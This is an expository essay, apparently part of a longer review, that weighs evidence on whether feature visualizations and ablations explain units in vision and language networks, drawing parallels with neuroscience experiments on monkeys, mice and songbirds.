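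This theorem rules out a guarantee that a preferred image reveals much about an arbitrary function, but the units people study are trained on photographs, and nobody has shown that such training tends to produce the awkward cases the proof relies on. If a function could be anything, a few strongly activating photographs wouldn't reveal much about it either. There is also evidence that preferred images are informative about real neurons, since photographs that resembled a neuron's evolved image evoked stronger responses on average in monkeys' IT cortex than photographs that didn't. Experiments are needed to determine how much a preferred image reveals about a typical unit.

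### Whether photographs take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues offer one such experiment, which they call a sanity check. If a synthesized image correctly shows the features a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

They tried this on the classifier Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They visualized units in its last layer, since the training labels settle what each of those should detect. They then compared activations in each layer of the network using a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most. The result for a layer is

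score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_vis is the similarity between the visualization and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.40 in some layer, a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the cat visualization at 0.32, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another.

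The score stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the network, where a cat photograph was about as similar to the cat visualization as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in low-level details, but expect it to match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects. Their conclusion seems a little too strong. A line drawing of a cat would probably also match poorly in many layers because it has no fur or color, but it could correctly show which shape matters. The comparison also covers only the output units of one older network, using one visualization method. The comparison is good evidence that these images are unusual inputs, but weaker evidence that they depict the wrong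 thing.

The researchers point out that a high score wouldn't prove a visualization right either. They recommend using feature visualization to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What people could predict between 2020 and 2023

Feature visualizations are made for people to look at, so a more direct test is whether someone who has seen them can predict how a unit will respond. Borowski and colleagues were the first to test this for units in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine synthesized images that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one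 that activated it strongly.

The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the synthesized images do carry information about photographs. But in a baseline where the reference images were photographs that strongly activate the unit, participants were right 92% of the time, felt more confident, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

The results do not appear to be due to unhelpful units or inexperienced participants. People did not do significantly better on units that earlier work had identified as easy to interpret, and in a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, as readers of papers often do, they scored 65% with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph.

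Defenders of feature visualization could answer that photographs may be enough for people to recognize other photographs that activate a unit, but can leave it unclear which part the unit responds to, such as the bird or the branch it sits on. If synthesized images make this clearer, they should help people predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, they placed a plain square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

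Crowdworkers scored 68% with synthesized images as a guide and 66% to 67% with photographs or a mixture of both, so the expected advantage did not appear. People who saw no reference images still scored 60%, and choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. The square's fixed size and shape may have made the task harder, since it couldn't cover just an eye and leave the rest of the face visible. But that would limit scores in every condition, and it is hard to see why it would hide an advantage of synthesized images in particular.

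These experiments used a single network, and larger or more accurate networks might have had clearer units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with pairs of photographs on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthesized images for every network. The gap was smaller for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits the idea that noise-like patterns help make synthesized images hard to read.

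The researchers also ran a harder version of the test, which bears most directly on ordinary behavior. The earlier tests used two photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. This one kept the same reference images but drew the photographs from less extreme points, such as the 95th percentile of activations. Scores fell sharply, and were close to chance when the reference images were synthesized. A photograph at the 95th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 19 in 20 photographs do, so even this version did not test typical inputs.

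Scores also fell a lot when the references were photographs, so part of the problem is that the reference images are extreme, whether or not they are synthetic. The harder test could be unfair, since a unit may respond to one feature at its peak and another at lower activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked for signs of this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump near the top. But two overlapping features could also produce a smooth curve, and if a unit does respond to a second feature at lower activations, its preferred image still leaves out something important.

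Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a different task, in which people matched five sets of natural images. They aimed to find the most that feature visualizations could tell a person about a unit.

### Recent tests with people

Some of these older scores probably overstate how well people understood the units. In the task with pairs of photographs, a participant may rule out the photograph that looks like the weakly activating references without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should give almost no information about what activates it. People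 still scored 60.0% for units in the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units in the network ViT-B/32.

This affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable in the 2023 experiment, with 83% against 80%, but the order reverses if one measures each score from its own baseline. The same effect probably doesn't explain why photographs beat synthesized images, since photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

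Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that people can't solve by elimination. They tested six vision transformers, a newer type of network than GoogLeNet, and studied features extracted with sparse autoencoders rather than individual units. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Single units often respond to several things, and researchers hope that each direction stands for only one.

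In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature was active. A score of 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation, and 100 to clicking on the strongest spot. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks, so participants had learned something about where these features occur. In the other task, participants described the feature in words. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

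The study analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people, but it does not answer the older question about synthesized images. Participants saw a synthesized image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in those photographs, so we cannot tell how much the synthesized image contributed. Participants also had to click where a feature appears in an image, and someone might do this well without being able to say which images activate the feature weakly.

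### Keeping synthesized images closer to photographs

Another reply to the critics is that they mostly tested a method from 2017, and newer methods produce less bizarre images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and lets the search change only how that detail is arranged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO on output units, using the task that involves covering parts of a photograph. People can already learn a lot about an output unit from its class name, so the test is less informative about units in the middle of a network.

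*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and does not maximize the activation at all. It starts with real photographs of the class an output unit represents or, for a unit inside the network, the photograph patches that activate it most. It runs these through the network, records how the activations in each channel are distributed, and adjusts the synthesized image until its activations have a similar distribution. Gradient ascent on the unit's activation would instead push some activations far beyond any that the photographs produce.

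To do this, the program sorts a channel's activations from lowest to highest, for both the synthesized image and the photographs, and reduces the squared difference between the two lists. If photographs of a dog produce a few high values in an "ear" channel, an image covered with fifty ears would produce far too many, and the program would remove most of the ears. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the chosen unit. Without this weighting, the image for a bird unit might include grass just because birds often stand on it.

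VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than MACO's. Görgün and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 used to generate the images assigned 99.9% of VITAL's to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate network, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's images. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images higher than those from competing methods, and their own descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct class.

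These results answer the complaint that visualizations look like nothing in the real world, but they are less convincing as evidence that the images help people predict a unit's behavior. The ratings measure how well an image fits a word or a set of photographs, and VITAL works by making the image resemble photographs. VITAL would presumably also do better on the sanity check of Geirhos and colleagues, but this would be weaker evidence than usual because VITAL optimizes something very close to what the check measures.

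It is also unclear what the synthesized image adds. VITAL needs photographs that activate the unit, and photographs beat synthesized images in the earlier experiments. The main user study compares VITAL with other ways of synthesizing images. A more informative test would show some people the VITAL image and others the photographs it came from, then ask both groups about inputs from the middle of the unit's activation range.

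### Mapping more than the peak

Neuroscientists have a different reply, which is that they no longer stop at one preferred image. *Functional bipartite invariance* asks which changes to a preferred image leave a neuron's response intact. For each neuron, the researchers computed 20 images that differ from one another as much as possible while each keeps most of the predicted response. Written as a formula, they looked for images x₁ to x₂₀ that

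maximize the average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs, subject to f(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 f(x*)

where f is the encoding model and x* is the MEI. They first tried the method on simulated neurons with known properties. Some of these respond to stripes only at an exact position, and for them the 20 images came out nearly identical. Others tolerate small shifts of the stripes, and the images showed those shifts.

For many real neurons in mouse V1, the images matched in one part of the receptive field, where the neuron required a fixed pattern, and varied in the other, where almost any piece of a certain texture worked. A single MEI could not have shown this, because it would contain only one piece of the texture, and a viewer might reasonably think the neuron needed exactly that piece.

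The researchers then showed the images to the mice and recorded from 500 of the same neurons, chosen because their images varied a lot. The images evoked 75% of the MEI's response on average, somewhat less than the 85% the model had predicted. The researchers also made images that differed from the MEI by the same amount but in random ways, and these evoked much weaker responses. So the model had correctly predicted which differences the neurons tolerate.

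The 20 images are more informative than a single image, but they cover only near-maximal responses, not weaker ones. All 20 are meant to evoke at least 85% of the maximum response, a level that only 0.006% of natural crops reached in the model.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* also examines the images that excite a neuron least. Many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 fire at a fair rate even when the screen is gray, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. The researchers ran the usual search on their digital twins to find both the least and the most exciting image for each neuron. They also ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. The lowest-ranked images had features in common, which means that something specific suppresses these neurons, and the preferred image alone would not show it.

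They then placed natural images along an axis according to how much they resembled the exciting feature or the suppressing one. Predicted activity rose roughly linearly along this axis. If that is right, these neurons come close to the one useful case in the theorem, where f is linear in a single variable and its values at the two ends are enough to predict the rest. But the two images are not much use until one knows which kind of similarity affects the neuron's response, because that determines the axis.

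One reason for caution is that the suppressing images come from digital twins. The researchers also note that differences in effective contrast may explain some of the suppression, even though they gave all images the same overall contrast. They did compare the models with recordings on how unevenly each neuron's responses are spread across images, which distinguishes neurons that respond to a few images from those that respond to many. Predicted and recorded values correlated moderately, at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. The analysis also focuses on neurons with graded responses, because a neuron that is silent for most photographs has no meaningful least-activating image when many unrelated images leave it equally silent.

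Mapping the whole range of responses is much easier for an artificial unit. A researcher can run a million photographs through the network itself, rather than rely on a digital twin that may be inaccurate, and show people examples from the top, middle and bottom of the range. The researcher could then use the harder task from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel to measure whether these examples help people predict how the unit responds to photographs that activate it only moderately.

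## The case for interventions inside the network

Researchers could map a unit's whole range well enough for people to predict its activation for any photograph and still not know whether that activation affects what the network does. To find out, they have to change the activation itself and see what happens to the output.

### Two kinds of control

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo called their V4 experiment "neural population control", and in one sense it was. They chose the images, and many of the neurons fired as intended. This is causal evidence about what drives the neurons' activity, but it doesn't show what effects that activity has.

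Causal inference has a notation for this difference, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain for neural networks. Writing do(Z = z) means setting Z to the value z regardless of what normally determines it, while everything downstream of Z runs as usual. Let A be the activity of a neuron or unit, and let Y be the behavior, such as an animal's choice or a network's output. Input control measures

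E[A | do(image = x₁)] − E[A | do(image = x₀)]

which is the average difference in activity between two images. An internal intervention measures

E[Y | do(A = a₁), image = x] − E[Y | do(A = a₀), image = x]

which holds the image fixed and compares the behavior at two levels of activity.

Showing a neuron's preferred image and watching the behavior can't replace the second experiment, because the image also affects the behavior through other neurons. Keeping the neuron's neighbors quiet reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because experimenters can only check the sites they record from.

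A small made-up network shows how far apart the two measurements can be. It receives two numbers from each image, f for the amount of fur and w for the amount of whiskers, both between 0 and 1. It has two units, U and V, and its output Y is a score for "cat":

U = f, V = w, Y = 0·U + 2·V

An image full of fur drives U to its maximum of 1, and knowing that U equals f is enough to predict U for every image. If each photograph shows either a cat with both fur and whiskers or an object with neither, U even predicts the cat score perfectly. But U's output weight is zero, so setting U to 0 on a photograph of a cat leaves the score at 2, while setting V to 0 lowers it to 0.

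Few real units have output weights of exactly zero, so the practical question is how well a unit's selectivity predicts its importance in brains and trained networks.

### Stimulating face neurons

Some neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex respond more to faces than to other objects. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky tested whether the activity of these neurons also affects what a monkey reports seeing (*Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, 2006).

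Two macaques saw a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and then looked at one of two targets to report whether it showed a face. On some trials, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex for 50 milliseconds. They had already measured how strongly the neurons at each site preferred faces, and stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others.

They fitted the monkeys' choices with a standard curve:

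P(face) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λI))

Here x is the visual signal, from −100 for a clear non-face to 100 for a clear face, and I is 1 when the current is on and 0 otherwise. The ratio λ/b gives the current's effect in units of visual signal. For example, if λ were 0.8 and b were 0.04, stimulation would have the same effect as raising x by 20.

Stimulation significantly shifted choices toward "face" at 19 of the 31 selective sites. Only one of the other 55 sites had this effect, and its selectivity was just below the cutoff. No site shifted choices toward "non-face". More selective sites produced larger shifts when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared (a correlation of 0.64). When it came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT, the correlation was not significant.

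For face neurons, selectivity predicted causal effect fairly well. But this result applies to clusters of neurons, since even a weak current excites many at once. The effect was much larger where neighboring sites also preferred faces.

The monkeys could also give only two answers, so their responses reveal little about what else the current changed. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues later examined the perception of faces and many other objects. According to the abstract of their 2017 paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*, stimulating a face patch (a region rich in face neurons) left the perception of many objects unchanged but altered that of some, including apples. It also altered the perception of certain objects that did not activate the patch. Researchers could not have predicted this last effect from a list of the images that excite the patch.

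Experiments that suppress face neurons support the same conclusion as the stimulation results. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, found that these neurons have a causal role in telling male from female faces. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, researchers inactivated one of twelve face patches, on one side of the brain, and monkeys became worse at finding faces even though they could move their eyes freely.

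### When silencing and lesions disagree

The effect of removing activity can depend on how one removes it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in zebra finches, which sing a learned courtship song (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). The brain area Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing.

When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds soon sang again, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled young birds' babbling. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so leakage into HVC probably did not explain the degraded songs. When they instead destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were nearly normal.

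The birds hadn't sung in between, so they can't have relearned the song by practicing. To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally. HVC can evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input.

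Someone who had only the drug results would probably have concluded that Nif generates part of the song. Similarly, temporarily silencing motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned pattern of two lever presses 700 milliseconds apart, even though rats in earlier experiments could still perform the pattern after permanent lesions to motor cortex.

It would be too simple to conclude that permanent lesions give the right answer. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques in animals, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. An animal that loses either one has only temporary trouble, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. The made-up network behaves like this if its output is

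Y = 2·max(U, V)

On a cat photograph, removing either unit U or unit V alone leaves the score at 2, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

A recovered behavior may also come from a circuit that now works differently. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in songbirds. The songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, although some activity in HVC remained abnormal.

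Even brief interventions on the same pathway can give different results. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that disturbing Nif's connections inside HVC with 200-millisecond light pulses produced no measurable change in the songs of four birds. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by Otchy and colleagues' results. He thinks any manipulation may show only part of the picture because the brain operates on several time scales (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

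### Selective units and important units

Artificial networks make these experiments much easier. A researcher can set any unit to any value, leave everything else alone and rerun the network on the same image. Ablation means setting a unit to a fixed value so that it no longer depends on the input.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether selective units matter more than others. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

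selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favorite class, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for its favorite class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from zeroing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small color photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. They warn that activation maximization may therefore be a misleading way to understand networks.

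However, they measured the damage averaged over all classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on one class out of 365 and has no effect on the others, the average falls by only about 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit does little damage on average, but found that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing scenes with beds.

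Bau, Zhu and colleagues carried out the most thorough version of this test in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They focused on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To label a unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the regions where a separate program found objects such as trees. They then removed units and measured how well the network could tell each kind of scene from all the others.

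The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on the training photographs and measured the damage on different photographs, so the ranking didn't simply fit noise. The pattern also held for classes other than ski resorts. When they removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average.

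This largely answers the worry that units with a clear meaning have no effect on the network's output. But Bau and colleagues first found the units that matter for a class and then looked at what they detect, while feature visualization starts with a unit's preferred image. Someone who starts there needs to know how often a unit with a striking preferred image matters. There is some evidence on this too, since the units that mattered for the most classes also matched their labels best.

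The researchers also switched units on, the closest equivalent to stimulating a brain, in a second network that generates pictures of buildings. Activating 20 "door" units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The same activation produced different doors in different places, and sometimes none. The effect of do(A = a) therefore depends on the activity in the rest of the network, and a single average would hide this.

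An ablation also can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), where they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the result, networks don't need to learn class selectivity and sometimes do better without it. This is a good reason not to assume that networks must rely on selective units, but it is weaker evidence about a particular selective unit in an existing network, which may still matter a great deal.

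### Self-repair

Language models provide the clearest evidence that a small ablation effect can be misleading. Each component usually adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a given word's score. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later components recompute their outputs.

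McGrath and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt. For most layers, the total effect of this ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though later components also lost an input they rely on. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was ablated. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

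The model's developers had not used dropout, which switches off random components during training, so there was no obvious reason for the model to have learned to work with components missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect in several families of models, using ordinary text and ablating individual attention heads, which are parts of a layer. They define

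self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect

where Δscore is the change in the correct word's score and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes the score even rose when they removed a helpful head.

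Some of this has nothing to do with other components taking over the job. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running sum by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows slightly. If nothing else changes,

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect

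Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the size of the sum offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

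In another mechanism, neurons in the model partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda point out that a head's true effect then becomes unclear. A head with a large direct effect and no total effect could be irrelevant, or it could be important but something else compensates for its loss. They think the problem is less serious for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a mechanism. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate will rarely change which ones stand out.

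The errors in the songbird and the language model go in opposite directions, so researchers can't apply one simple correction to every ablation result. Suddenly silencing Nif makes it look more important for song than it is in the long run, because HVC needs time to adjust. Ablating a head in the language model can make it look less important than its direct effect suggests, because later components compensate within the same computation.

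### States that no input produces

Defenders of input control can fairly reply that even a bizarre-looking synthesized image evokes activity the network can produce from an input. Rushing and Nanda note that an ablation may create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Nobody trained the network to handle such states, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

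The made-up network can illustrate this too. Let its output be

Y = 2V − 5·|U − V|

U equals V on every photograph, so the last term is zero and doesn't affect the network's scores. But setting U to 0 on a cat photograph changes the score from 2 to −3. This drop comes entirely from a mismatch between U and V that never occurs in photographs, although anyone who ran only this ablation would conclude that the network relies heavily on U to recognize cats.

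The same objection applies to microstimulation, since a burst of current makes many neurons fire together in a way that vision probably never does. The objection is weaker against Afraz, Kiani and Esteky's result, because if the effects were just erratic products of an unnatural state, they would be unlikely to push choices toward "face" specifically at face-selective sites and at the right time.

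In artificial networks, researchers can try to stay closer to ordinary states, for example by replacing a unit's activation with its value on another real input instead of zero. In one head studied by Rushing and Nanda, setting the output to zero shrank the running sum on every word tested, while substituting the output from other text shrank it on about 91% of them. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the divisor S fixed during the ablation.

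No replacement value for a unit's activation is safe in every case. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in an image network to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because many units in such networks output zero for most images, so later layers often receive zeros and rarely receive the average. Using the unit's activation from another real input gives it a realistic value, but the combination with the other units' activations can still be one that no real input produces.

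### Matching causal claims to evidence

Several papers from 2026 try to turn these lessons into rules. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on both fields and propose five principles, all subject to the warning that results depend on how one measures:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a unit, a circuit or a whole population, as a hypothesis.
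2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions or across separately trained networks, and revise the first choice if necessary.

A preferred image mostly helps with the first two principles, by suggesting what to study and what information it might carry. Ablation can show that the system uses the information. The third principle requires more than either, because removing a component could cause the same damage under many different functions. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed function in advance and deriving predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should not.

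Their example for the fourth principle comes from mice preparing a movement. Researchers silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, and its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover in time. The comparison suggests that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

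Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the wording of a claim should match one of three levels of causal evidence: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. For a supposed fur unit, the levels might look like this:

| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is more active for photographs with fur | Association | Activations on labeled photographs |
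| Adding fur to an image activates the unit | Intervention on the input | Pairs of images that differ only in fur |
| The unit's activity raises the "cat" score | Intervention on the unit | Changed activations with the image held fixed |
| Without this unit, the network would not have called this photograph a cat | Counterfactual | A rerun of the same photograph, and a statement of what else stays fixed |

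The second and third claims are on the same level, so calling a study "causal" isn't enough. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating, which would separate the two. They consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable without extra information. This seems too strict for a single ablation in an artificial network. The network gives the same output every time, and anyone can rerun the same photograph with the unit removed, whereas an experimenter can't repeat the same trial in an animal.

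They also warn against treating evidence that something is sufficient as evidence that it is necessary. In the network with Y = 2·max(U, V), setting U to 1 is enough to produce a high cat score, but V can produce a high score without U. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could interpret about half as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without implying causation.

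Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. A paper's abstract should state whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, describe how to test each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For an ablation that has no effect, one such assumption is that the unit carries the information alone. If many units share it, removing one may change nothing.

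Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the people who coded them saw only abstracts and basic details, where no such section would appear. In a smaller audit that searched the main texts, none of the ten papers had such a section, but six discussed some of their assumptions.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes a more specific demand that bears on the problem of unnatural states. The result of an internal intervention is an average,

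θ = E[score(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

where D is the set of inputs and Π the set of interventions, each with its probabilities. Anyone who reports θ should state both. Swapping each internal variable with a probability of 0.1 tests a mild disturbance, and swapping each with a probability of 0.5 tests a severe one, so an explanation could pass one test and fail the other.

Asiaee also asks for error margins. With scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires about 740 randomly drawn tests to estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to get within 0.01. More tests don't make the interventions more natural, but if Π is stated, readers can judge whether the network would ever enter such states by itself.

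## The case that artificial networks need their own standards

Neuroscientists developed many of their methods to cope with noisy recordings, short sessions and unknown wiring. People who study artificial networks have none of these problems, so one could conclude that neuroscience is the wrong place to look for standards.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, lists the differences between studying artificial networks and studying brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He writes that he knows little about neuroscience, but that his job often seems much easier than a neuroscientist's. Brilliant people have studied the brain for decades and have only started to understand it, so he thinks anyone who wants faster progress on networks should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". According to *What's going on in computational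 neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of a talk Olah gave to neuroscientists that year, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who can't figure out the models probably can't figure out the brain either.

Olah's note is about research strategy and doesn't specify which tests a claim about a unit should pass. Those tests differ from one advantage to the next.

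### What happens to each standard

Noise is the simplest case. Most artificial networks respond identically every time they receive the same input, so the noise variance V is zero and the noise ceiling is √(S/(S + 0)), or 1. Researchers don't need to correct for noise, but their task is harder because they can't attribute prediction errors to it. If predictions for a neuron correlate at 0.6 with its responses, noise may account for much of the shortfall. For a unit in such a network, the same correlation means that the explanation fails to account for 64% of the variance. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues more generally that neuroscientists often attribute puzzling results to inputs they didn't record or to a change in the animal's state, and that people who study artificial networks can't do the same.

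Researchers can also show an animal only a limited number of images. The mice in the 2019 experiment saw about 5,000 photographs, whereas Olah says it isn't unusual to record how every unit in a network responds to millions. Held-out inputs are still necessary when there is no noise to fit, because someone who describes a unit after looking at the nine photographs that activate it most will tend to choose a description that suits those nine. Researchers also still need to come up with rival stimuli. They can easily measure how strongly a brown carpet activates a supposed fur unit, but they have to think of testing carpets first.

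Statistical significance means little in very large datasets. Across a million photographs, a correlation of 0.003 between a unit's activation and the presence of fur gives p < 0.01, so researchers should report how strong the relationship is.

Researchers who study artificial networks also have less excuse for being selective. Neuroscientists usually concentrate on neurons that respond reliably and that their models predict well. A convolutional network reuses the same weights at every position in the image, so it has far fewer distinct units to study. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in human V1. A researcher who can test all 1,000 shouldn't publish results only for the dozen with the most appealing visualizations.

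An artificial unit automatically meets the same-cell standard until the developers train the network further. After that, channel 447 of a layer, for example, may do something different than before.

Neuroscientists rarely know how the neurons they record from are connected. Even a complete wiring diagram might not show which connections excite and which inhibit, or how strongly. So nobody expects them to check a claim about a neuron against its inputs. In an artificial network all the weights are available, and Olah thinks people can sometimes read the algorithm from them. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for more evidence for claims about artificial networks. If a unit supposedly detects cars by combining windows and wheels, its connections from the window and wheel units should have positive weights. A tougher test is to write a replacement for part of the network from scratch and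 splice it in. Olah reports that Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2021 with a large part of a network.

Finally, no two brains are alike, so a neuroscientist can't study a neuron that a colleague found, and the colleague will soon lose access to it too. But anyone can download InceptionV1 and check Olah's statement that unit 4c:447 detects cars. A claim about a unit should therefore come with everything others need to repeat the test. If a company keeps the weights secret, outsiders have to take the claim on trust. However, a thousand people who study the same copy of InceptionV1 have still studied only one subject, so any claim about networks in general must still meet the usual requirement to test several individuals.

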